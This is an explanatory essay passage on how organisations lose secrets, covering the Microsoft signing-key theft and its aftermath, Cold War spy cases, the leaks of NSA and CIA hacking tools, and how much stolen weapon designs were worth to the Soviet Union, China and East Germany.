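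Some keys are hard to replace because they are built into objects such as SIM cards. In 2015 The Intercept, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had broken into Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, to get the keys that encrypt mobile phone calls. A spy service with these keys can record calls from the air and decode them without leaving a trace on the phone network. After an investigation of about a week, Gemalto said the two agencies probably had attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It insisted that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, and that any stolen keys would expose calls only on older 2G networks. But the leaked documents describe agents collecting keys on their way from SIM makers to phone companies, so the agencies could have got many keys without breaching Gemalto's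 main systems. A week was also very little time to rule out a theft from four or five years earlier.

A company can also make each key less powerful. After the 2009 attack, Google redesigned its login system to record most of the tokens it issues in a database. Google can then reject a forged token, even one with a valid signature, because it has no record of issuing it. This doesn't work when another company's service has to check the token. Amazon gives every user separate keys, and Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that at least one major cloud company already used each of the protections it recommended, so Microsoft could not say they were impractical.

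Logging helps a key's owner detect a theft sooner and find the weakness that allowed it, but it does not prevent theft. The board recommended that cloud companies record every access to a signing key and keep the records for at least two years after the key expires. Microsoft lacked the logs it needed to find out how or when its key was stolen.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. SecurityWeek reported at the time that Microsoft planned to move its signing keys into hardware modules and replace them automatically and often, with no possibility of human access. The table compares the weaknesses the review board described with the changes Microsoft has reported.

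| Protection | Consumer login system in 2023 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Secure key storage | Too weak, according to the review board | Keys held in hardware modules by September 2024 |
| Rotation | By hand until 2021, then none | Automatic by September 2024 |
| Limits on what a key can open | One key signed for all consumer accounts and, through a flaw, opened business accounts | Microsoft fixed the flaw in summer 2023 |
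| Mailbox logs for customers | Detailed log only with a premium licence | Microsoft no longer charges extra for the log |

The September 2024 changes covered Microsoft's consumer and business login systems, in its public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) confirms the move to hardware protection and automatic key rotation. Microsoft also began moving the signing software onto confidential computers, which keep data encrypted while they process it. By November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts, according to Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*.

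A hardware module would block many of the ways the key could have escaped, including through a crash dump, so Microsoft could improve its defences without knowing how the hackers got the key. But it also cannot show that it has fixed the particular weakness they used. In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025), Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, says only that the improvements help against the methods "we suspect the actor used".

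Most of the public evidence that the repairs are finished and working comes from Microsoft. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the initiative's objectives as achieved, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that 99.97% of its staff's accounts and devices now use logins that resist phishing. These logins would help against the method hackers used to get into RSA's customers, but they offer little protection against someone who can forge the login token.

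The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that CISA ask the big cloud companies every year which of these protections they used, and publish their answers and any refusals to reply. The board can no longer press for this itself, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

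## Have intelligence agencies kept their own secrets?

Intelligence agencies have often failed to keep their own secrets, although few organisations spend as much on security or know as much about spying. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA have all lost some of their most valuable secrets, and so did the KGB, which worked under much harsher rules.

### What the United States spends

The US government spent about $18.4 billion protecting classified information in fiscal year 2017, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Contractors spent another $1.49 billion. The government's largest expenses were protecting classified computer systems ($6.59 billion) and managing and planning security ($5.45 billion). Physical security, such as guards and alarms, cost $2.63 billion, and clearances and other vetting cost $2.14 billion.

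Keeping secrets from spies costs more than agencies report. A declassified survey form, the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2021), excludes counterintelligence, the general protection of property and staff, and anyone who spends less than 51% of their time on classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office could not audit the figures agencies sent in. In its *2018 Report to the President*, the office's director stopped reporting this kind of statistic until he could collect more accurate data.

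Reported spending more than doubled between 2008 and 2017. Part of the rise came from including the intelligence agencies in the total starting in 2013, which added about $1.87 billion that year, according to ExecutiveGov. Another part was a reaction to earlier losses, and the Federation of American Scientists links major changes in security policy to the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010. But inspectors in 2017 found a 63% error rate in the marking of classified documents, and agencies they revisited had fixed only 39% of the problems from earlier inspections.

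These totals give a sense of scale, but they date from after the years when John Walker, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen were spying.

### John Walker and the Navy's codes

The Navy encrypted its messages on machines whose settings changed regularly according to a printed key list. Anyone with both the machine and the list could read the messages. In October 1967 Walker, a Navy communications specialist who was short of money, copied a key list and took it to the Soviet embassy in Washington.

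Three months later North Korea captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, carrying a KW-7, the cipher machine American forces used most. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the armed services considered a captured machine harmless without the key lists, which Walker was already selling. Changing the keys did not end Walker's access, because he could copy each new list. After he retired from the Navy in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, kept him supplied. Walker also recruited his brother and his son. The KGB paid him about $1 million over almost twenty years, according to FBI Studies (2015).

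A KGB defector said in 1985 that Walker's information had let the Soviets decipher over a million messages. In *Ultra and the Walker Case*, Smith (1997), a US Navy captain, says this figure is probably too low. But he also thinks many of the messages were months old by the time the Soviets read them, so their tactical value was doubtful. In his view, the worst damage was that the Soviet navy learned how far behind it was and what the next American weapons would do. Walker claimed he had supplied mostly outdated key lists, but few commentators believe him.

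Soviet ships kept turning up in the right place to watch American exercises, and from the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, suspected that something was wrong. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable ship movements. Smith suggests that the NSA, which was responsible for the codes, may have been reluctant to suspect its own systems. Replacing those systems worldwide would also have been very expensive, and Walker and Whitworth would have passed the replacements to the Soviets too. Walker evaded another safeguard, the renewal of his clearance, by forging the papers.

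His wife, Barbara, found out within a year of his first visit to the embassy but did not go to the FBI until November 1984, after they had divorced. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the agent who interviewed her noticed she was drinking vodka, decided her story did not merit follow-up, and sent in a report that the Boston office filed away. A supervisor found it a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after he left 127 classified documents at a dead drop, a hiding place where a spy leaves material for collection.

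### Aldrich Ames and the CIA's Soviet sources

Ames ran the branch that checked whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine, so he could find out about nearly all of them. He was in debt and facing a divorce settlement. In April 1985 he offered the KGB information for $50,000. His visits to the Soviet embassy raised no alarm because the CIA had authorised him to meet an official there.

On 13 June Ames handed over documents identifying more than ten of the top CIA and FBI sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) says he carried five to seven pounds of paper out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer inspected packages. The Soviets arrested his victims one after another and executed many of them. According to the CIA Inspector General, the agency lost essentially all its Soviet sources in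 1985 and 1986.

The CIA noticed the losses within months. It first suspected Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed employee who had fled the country that September, but by the end of 1985 it knew that he could not have betrayed all the lost sources. In January 1986 it sharply reduced the number of people who could see new cases. The new sources survived, possibly because of the restrictions or because Ames moved to Rome later that year. Some officials later concluded that the problem had gone away. The search, which the CIA had assigned to only four officers in late 1986, almost stopped between 1988 and 1990.

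Ames paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in late 1989, but the officer who looked into his finances did not think several large cash transactions were particularly significant. In 1991 Ames passed a polygraph, as he had in 1986. Nobody had told the examiners about his spending. The Inspector General blamed this partly on excessive compartmentalization, which kept counterintelligence staff and the security office from sharing what they knew. Compartmentalization, which protected the new sources, therefore also made it harder to identify Ames.

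The CIA and FBI each put two officers on the case in 1991. In August 1992 investigators matched Ames's bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI found a note to the Russians in his household trash in September 1993 and arrested him the following February. He had received roughly $2.5 million. The Inspector General concluded that Ames had gone undetected for so long "because the Agency effort was inadequate", not because he was careful.

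### Robert Hanssen inside the FBI

Hanssen worked in Soviet counterintelligence at the FBI, where his job was to help catch spies. He spied from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) says he gave away American plans for nuclear war and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were later executed. Ames had already named two of the three.

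In 25 years the FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances, and it repeated his background check only once. He identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources by reading files in an unmonitored records room. Later he searched the FBI's case system for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. The system could log such searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation.

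His colleagues missed several better clues:

- In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor did nothing.
- In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned him.
- In 1993 he approached a Russian intelligence officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. Russia protested to Washington, but the FBI's investigation did not identify him. He followed its progress on the FBI's own computers.
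- Later the FBI caught him trying to install password-cracking software. He said he needed it to connect a printer.

The FBI was convinced the spy worked for the CIA and spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, when a former Russian intelligence officer supplied material from the KGB's file on him. Agents arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that some of the FBI's security improvements were still incomplete or missing six years after the arrest.

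### Stolen hacking tools

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The newest files in its first release dated from 2013, so the thief may have had them for about three years. A release in April 2017 included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which the two governments blamed on the Russian military. The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

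Nobody has publicly established who took the tools. Many analysts suspect Russia, but an insider could also have leaked them, or an NSA hacker could have left them on a computer that someone else controlled. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took home an enormous quantity of secret files over about two decades. He went to prison for keeping them, but prosecutors never accused him of giving them to the Shadow Brokers. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools months before the first release. Symantec thought the group had probably copied them from an NSA attack. If so, the NSA exposed those tools by using them, and better security at its headquarters would not have prevented it.

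The CIA's case is clearer. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the agency's hacking files under the name Vault 7. They came from Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had copied them the previous spring and was angry with his managers. A jury convicted him of the theft in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. There is no public evidence that he was working for a foreign state, but every foreign state could read what WikiLeaks published.

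A CIA task force investigated the loss in 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released parts of its report in 2020. The task force called the unit's everyday security "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, the agency had not compartmentalized most of its cyber weapons, and it had no effective controls on removable drives. The unit kept such poor records of user activity that the task force could only estimate that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also admitted that the CIA might never have known about the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them.

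### Did harsher controls work better for Moscow?

The Soviet Union lost secrets even though it restricted travel and contact with foreigners, kept Western diplomats in Moscow under heavy surveillance and executed traitors. Ames alone exposed many Soviet officials who were working for the CIA, some of them inside the KGB.

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a radar design bureau in Moscow, gave the CIA documents on Soviet aircraft radars and missiles from 1979 to 1985. He carried papers home under his coat at lunchtime and photographed them. When his institute began requiring staff to hand in their building passes to borrow secret documents, the CIA forged him a second pass. The institute dropped the rule for a time after women on the staff complained that they could not go out to shop without their passes. David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* (2015) reports a US Air Force estimate that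 Tolkachev saved it about $2 billion in research and development. The estimate is rough and comes from an organisation that was pleased with his material, but even a tenth of that sum would have been an excellent return for the CIA.

Soviet security made the operation harder. The CIA turned Tolkachev away for more than a year, partly because it feared a KGB trap, and its officers could meet him only about twenty times in six years. But the KGB caught him because Howard betrayed him, not because its own controls worked. Harsh rule may also have led Tolkachev to spy. He hated the system partly because Stalin's police had executed his wife's mother.

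Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel, worked in the directorate that stole Western technology. In 1981 and early 1982, under the code name Farewell, he gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents and identified some 250 KGB officers. France ran him through its domestic security service, which had no Moscow station for the KGB to watch. The operation ended when Vetrov stabbed his mistress in a car and killed a man who approached. He was already in prison for the killing when the KGB learned of his spying. It executed him, by most accounts in 1985.

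The Soviet cipher mistake that made Venona possible was a production shortcut. Soviet cipher clerks turned a message into digits with a codebook, then added random digits from a page of a one-time pad, dropping any tens. If the digits are truly random, nobody else has the page and the clerks never use it again, the cipher is unbreakable. But in early 1942, with German armies deep inside the country, the Soviet office that made the pads printed duplicates of about 35,000 pages. If messages M₁ and M₂ use the same page K, the encrypted versions are C₁ = M₁ + K and C₂ = M₂ + K. A codebreaker can subtract one from the other:

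C₁ − C₂ = M₁ − M₂.

The random digits cancel out, leaving a combination of two messages full of predictable words and phrases. American codebreakers still needed years to read parts of about 3,000 cables, including those that exposed the atomic spies. They read about half of the KGB's New York messages from 1944 but under 2% of those from 1942. Moscow learned of Venona from its spies in the late 1940s but could not take back messages the Americans had already recorded.

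### Why detection took so long

| Case | First theft | Source identified | Interval | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1967 | 1985 | About 17 years | His former wife |
| Ames | 1985 | 1993 | About 8 years | Lost agents, bank records and trash |
| Hanssen | 1979 | 2000 | 21 years | The KGB's file on him |
| NSA tools | Unknown | Never publicly | Unknown | The thief published them |
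| Vault 7 | 2016 | 2017 | About 1 year | WikiLeaks published them |
| Tolkachev | 1979 | 1985 | About 6 years | A former CIA employee |
| Vetrov | 1981 | About 1983 | About 2 years | Accounts differ |

The decisive clue in these cases came from relatives, defectors or the thief's decision to publish, not from internal controls. The financial inquiry into Ames may be an exception. Network break-ins, such as those reported at the CIA and FBI in 2026, may follow a different pattern.

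Walker, Ames and Hanssen all passed their first background checks and volunteered to spy years later, when their circumstances had changed. The KGB paid them roughly $4 million between them. In 2017, the US government spent that much on protecting classified information about every two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because the KGB also had to pay its officers and could not get volunteers on demand. But once a trusted employee offers to sell secrets, the cost to the spy service can be very small.

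Several cheap measures might have stopped these men sooner. The CIA could have searched bags at the door, and the FBI could have reviewed the searches its computers already recorded. Both agencies could have looked into unexplained wealth promptly. They failed more because they were reluctant to suspect colleagues than because they lacked money.

Suspicion can also do harm. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, hunted for Soviet agents so aggressively that he damaged the careers of loyal officers. The Inspector General thought CIA counterintelligence had still not recovered its standing twenty years later, which may have contributed to the weak search for Ames. The FBI also vigorously pursued the wrong CIA officer, which left Hanssen free to keep spying. Routine checks of everyone are fairer than a hunt based on a hunch, and they can find spies nobody suspects.

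## How much was the stolen material worth to the thief?

Stolen material is valuable to a state if it lets the state do something sooner or more cheaply than it could have alone. A thief with a signing key can forge a login within seconds, but a drawing of a jet engine is useful only to someone who can make the parts.

The earlier calculation of what a security program gains treated the rival as having the new ability from the day of the theft. In practice there is usually a lag, L, while the thief turns the stolen material into something that works. If T is the date of the theft and R is the date at which the thief would have had the same ability without stealing, the theft saves

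R − min(T + L, R).

Suppose a spy service steals an engine design in 2000 and its engineers need fifteen years to build the engine. The theft saves them three years if they would otherwise have finished an engine of their own in 2018, and no time if they would have finished it in 2012. The time saved is also the most that perfect secrecy could have gained for the owner.

### How much time did spying save on the Soviet bomb?

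The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed many of the scientists, estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved them one to two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports his view as "months or even years". Georgy Flerov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist, told an interviewer that spying saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

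John Earl Haynes makes a stronger claim in his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He says the Soviets learned which American methods had failed, and so built their bomb with "only a fraction of the cost", the time and the manpower. He is surely right that they avoided some blind alleys, but the claim about time and manpower does not fit the known figures. The Americans took about three years from the Army's takeover in 1942 to their first test. The Soviets took four years from the start of their crash program in August 1945, after more than two years of a small research project. By 1951 their program employed over 600,000 people, more than had worked on the Manhattan Project during the war. This comparison is rough, because the Soviet figure includes miners and dates from two years after the first Soviet test. Haynes may still be right that the bomb would have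 cost the Soviets far more without spies.

In the 1990s Russian scientists and intelligence veterans argued bitterly over who deserved credit for the bomb, so both groups had an interest in the answer. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, explains that national pride was also at stake, because many Russians wanted to know whether their country could make advances without borrowing from the West. Flerov had an obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution. Holloway had no such stake, and his estimate is probably the best available.

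The 1949 Soviet atomic test shocked Americans, which made the theft look more valuable than it was. Most of the surprise probably came from underestimating Soviet scientists. According to the foreword to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, American planners had assumed that Moscow was about a decade away from a usable weapon, and the test came at least five years earlier than they expected. In 1945, according to the New York Review of Books, many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviets were too backward to build a bomb for many years. But Leningrad had Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, and in 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that about 10 kilograms of the right uranium would be enough for a bomb.

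### How Kurchatov used the material

Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, used the stolen reports to decide what to work on and to check his colleagues' results. He wrote to a senior official that the reports provided "very important guidelines for our research". *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes the reports' contents and how Kurchatov used them.

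The first important document was a British report of July 1941 that concluded an atomic bomb was feasible. Moscow had it by October but did nothing with it for about a year, because German armies were approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. When the physicist Igor Kurchatov saw it in late 1942, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

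Klaus Fuchs then told the Soviets why a simple gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium from a reactor, which they could not have worked out for themselves at the time. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of metal into another. Reactor plutonium contains atoms that split spontaneously and release neutrons, which start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb fizzles. The designers have to squeeze the plutonium with explosives instead, which is much harder. Los Alamos had worked on a plutonium gun until measurements ruled it out in 1944. The Soviets had no plutonium to measure, so without Fuchs they might have wasted time on the same design.

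Kurchatov and Khariton, who headed the weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb for their first test. They were under great pressure to finish quickly, and they knew this design had already worked in New Mexico and over Nagasaki. Their colleagues later joked that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot and who would go to prison if the test failed. Holloway does not believe the list existed, but the story explains why a proven design appealed to them.

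Kurchatov had to hide where his information came from. He kept stolen documents in his desk drawer and passed on some of their contents without naming the source. Many of his scientists assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired what they took to be his intuition. This secrecy protected the spies, but it kept most of the people building the bomb from seeing documents that could have helped them.

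### Why uranium limited the gain

A stolen bomb design did not give the Soviet Union the uranium it needed to build the bomb. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough. Their geologists had barely looked for it, and known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped. General Groves tried to buy up the world's supply, and in December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but he had underestimated how much remained to be found. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany.

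Of the 600,000 people in the Soviet program in 1951, about 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe and more than 100,000 were searching for or mining it in the Soviet Union. Spying could not have removed the need for this work, which occupied about half the workforce. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That one find may have saved about as much time, at that stage, as the lower estimates attribute to all the spying.

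Kurchatov first promised the bomb for 1947, but problems producing its plutonium fuel, including a reactor that had to close for a year, helped delay it until 1949. Soviet physicists could have designed their own bomb while other people mined uranium and built reactors. If the design would have taken them five years, and the plutonium was going to take four regardless, then stealing the design saved only one year. Soviet agents also stole some information on how to produce the fuel, which was worth more because fuel was the bottleneck.

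### What could perfect secrecy have gained?

Perfect secrecy would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb until 1950 or 1951. The Soviets obtained highly enriched uranium in 1951, and Holloway says they would have used it for their first bomb if they had obtained it earlier. A uranium bomb can use the simple gun design, so they could have built one without stealing the plans for the plutonium bomb. In 1951 they also tested a design of their own, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. Both efforts benefited from earlier spying, so a program with no stolen information might have needed a little longer.

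Even without spies, the Soviet Union would have learned something about the Manhattan Project, because in August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb had been made. The report left out the most sensitive details, but Soviet engineers used it as a guide to which methods were worth trying.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, so another one or two would have extended it by a quarter to a half, which could have mattered a great deal. According to Haynes, Stalin gave North Korea three reasons for finally approving an attack on the South, one of which was that the Soviet Union now had the bomb. The invasion came in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. If the test had been delayed by even one year, Stalin would not have had that reason, although nobody can know whether he would have refused. Haynes also thinks the world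 would have been safer if the Soviet Union had got the bomb under one of Stalin's successors, but a delay of one or two years would not have been enough, because Stalin lived until March 1953.

### Stolen ideas that did not work

Fuchs also told Moscow about early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. In 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe argued that this had done little harm, because American work in 1950 had shown that the ideas were wrong on every important point. He argued that a Soviet program based on them "must have led to the same failure". Edward Teller, the main American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, disagreed. He thought the Soviets might have developed a better idea from the early ones.

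Soviet records mostly support Bethe. Holloway describes the research of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapon scientist who had access to closed archives. The American information first interested the Soviets in a hydrogen bomb but gave them no workable design. They kept working on a version of the failed American concept, which they called the "tube", until early 1954. Their first hydrogen bomb, tested in August 1953, used a different idea, proposed by Andrei Sakharov.

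Fuchs had even passed on one principle, radiation implosion, that later proved central to the successful design. The Americans did not understand its importance until 1951, and the Soviets did not until 1954. The tip may have helped Soviet physicists eventually, but for years they could not tell it apart from the useless ideas in their files.

### A bomber copied from the real thing

The most successful Soviet copy of the period was the Tu-4 bomber, modeled on the American B-29. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan. The Soviet Union was still neutral in that war, so it kept them. In 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, measured and drew its pieces, and kept another as a reference. The Tu-4 flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

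The engineers could check their work against the original aircraft by weighing its parts and flying it. They also had an experienced aircraft industry. They used a Soviet engine, from a line developed under American licence, instead of copying the original engine. Even so, the work was hard. American aluminium sheets came in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so either the mills had to change or engineers had to recalculate the strength and weight of the parts.

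Copying the B-29 as the Tu-4 gave the Soviet Union a bomber that could carry an atomic bomb, probably several years sooner than it could have designed one. But an exact copy of a weapon has the original's weaknesses too, and arrives several years later. The B-29 was a wartime design, and in October 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters shot down so many over Korea that the Americans stopped using them there in daylight.

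### Are modern weapons too complex to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying of this kind no longer works for the most advanced weapons. Their main reason is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 has 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, so the number of possible problems grows much faster than the number of parts.

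The Gillis say that a thief needs two things to benefit from stolen designs. The first is the ability to use them, which includes laboratories, test sites, precise machine tools and skilled workers. The second is the experience of the people who made the original. Early in the twentieth century, general skills were enough for an industrial country. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany matched it within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp already made excellent armour and guns. Spying had little to do with it, because German naval planners had ignored much of what they knew about the British ship.

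Their best example of stolen information that the thief could not use involves John Walker's Navy spy ring, which also helped the Soviets learn how the United States made quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make the propellers. Stealth aircraft require similar precision, since three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's ability to evade radar.

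The main modern case is China's J-20 stealth fighter, which the Gillis compare with the American F-22. China had extensive foreign help, stolen files, and parts of an American F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. Work on the J-20 still took about twenty years, from the late 1990s until it entered service in 2017, roughly as long as the Americans had spent on the F-22. The Gillis judged that the J-20's shape made it easier to detect from the sides and rear than the F-22, and that its software was probably worse too.

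Engines were the clearest weakness. From 2010 to 2015, China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. The engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, so China used weaker Russian and Chinese engines instead. Chinese engines on an older fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian original. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* notes that the countries that make engines have built up their expertise over decades. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis add that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure.

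The cost evidence is weaker. The Gillis cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent, but their figures imply 16 to 30 percent. More importantly, these are prices per aircraft, while stolen designs should mainly reduce the cost of research and development.

### What the fighters show about theft

American officials have repeatedly said that theft helped China build the J-20 and the J-31, a smaller stealth fighter that looks a lot like the F-35. Frank Kendall's Senate testimony suggested the same. Officials could see classified evidence, but they also had reasons to emphasise the threat when asking for money for new aircraft or better security. A similar shape is only weak evidence of copying, because engineers trying to avoid the same radars will choose some of the same shapes.

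Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the Gillis' article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. One difficulty with the Gillis' argument is that China may not have wanted an F-22. If its air force wanted a different mix of range, speed and stealth, some of the J-20's differences from the F-22 are choices rather than failures. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without stolen data. When the project began, China had mostly built combat aircraft based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Its industry started far behind and still took no longer than the Americans, so it may have received a lot of help.

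China has also made considerable progress since the Gillis wrote. It now fits Chinese engines to the J-20 as standard and had built more than 200 of the aircraft by 2025. The more powerful engine that had caused so much trouble has reportedly flown on test aircraft. In November 2024 China displayed the J-35A, which it developed from the J-31, and in September 2025 it released footage of a naval version taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. China therefore entered 2026 with two types of stealth fighter, though outsiders still can't measure how well either one evades radar.

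The Gillis were right that stolen files did not give China a quick copy. They also acknowledged that China could catch up by building its own industry and solving the problems one at a time, which seems to be what happened. Stolen data probably helped, but there is no good estimate of how many years it saved.

A thief can also use stolen files to counter a weapon without copying it. Data on how the F-35 reflects radar could help China design radars and missiles to find it, which is much easier than building an F-35. Adolf Tolkachev's documents were valuable to the US Air Force because it wanted to defeat Soviet radars and had no need to copy them. The Gillis consider such countermeasures less valuable because they only cancel the other side's advantage, but that may be enough for a country that expects to defend itself against the F-35.

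### Tacit knowledge

Much of what the Chinese engineers lacked was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't get from documents. Someone can read a good description of how to weld and still make bad welds. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the role of tacit knowledge in designing nuclear weapons, partly by interviewing American designers. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". A spy can photograph documents that contain explicit knowledge, but to get tacit knowledge a spy service usually has to recruit the people who have it, as China did with the B-2 engineer Noshir Gowadia.

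MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that if documents were enough to build a bomb, each new nuclear power should have built its own much faster than the first. The Soviet Union had the American design and took four years. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and still needed more than five, from January 1947 to October 1952. Both countries were short of money and materials after the war, so lack of skill was only part of the reason they took so long. But their experience suggests that knowing the design was far from enough.

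Even the original owner can lose this kind of skill. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argued that the practical ability to build nuclear weapons could disappear if people stopped using it. Something similar later happened on a small scale with Fogbank, a secret warhead material. When the United States needed more, it had few records of how it had made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. The Gillis say that recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. They also cite a 2017 Air Force study that found that restarting F-22 production, six years after it had stopped, would cost $10 billion, even though the Air Force already owned every blueprint. Part of that money would pay for factories and tools.

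Able people can, however, replace some of the missing experience with calculation. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. In about three years they produced a plausible design for an implosion bomb, the more difficult kind. But they did not have to make plutonium, shape explosives or get a device to work. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a bomb besides the will to build one, and a paper design does not replace the processing plants, electronics specialists, test site or institutions able to manage a huge construction project that are on that list.

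Tacit knowledge also helps explain the dispute over the W-88 warhead. China had exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, so by the 1980s its designers had plenty of experience. They could learn a lot from a few facts about the warhead's size and shape, because they could use them to judge which of their own ideas were worth pursuing. This fits the conclusion in the American damage assessment that spying had probably sped up China's work. But those facts would not have taught them how to manufacture the warhead, and a country with no weapon program would have gained much less from them.

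### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Histories of single weapons can't settle how much the stolen material was worth, because we can't observe how each program would have gone without the spies. The best statistical evidence comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, collected technical information in the West. A Stasi database listing this material survived the collapse of the state. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses its records of 189,725 items that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. Most of the informants were ordinary engineers and other salaried employees, not heads of department.

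Each record gives the date, the source and some keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match items to industries, such as electronics or chemicals. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which measures how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, and tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information later caught up with their West German counterparts. The test allowed for each side's own research and for how far behind the East had started.

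They found that industries with more stolen information did catch up faster. A large increase in the flow, equal to one standard deviation, narrowed the productivity gap by about 6.9 percentage points. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much the flow typically varied.)

Glitz and Meyersson ran two tests to address the possibility that the Stasi may have sent its spies after industries that were going to improve anyway. In one, they counted only information from informants who were already in place at the start, before anyone could know how the industries would develop. In the other, they used cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main one. The stolen information also did not predict how other developed countries performed against West Germany, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect a slowdown in the West.

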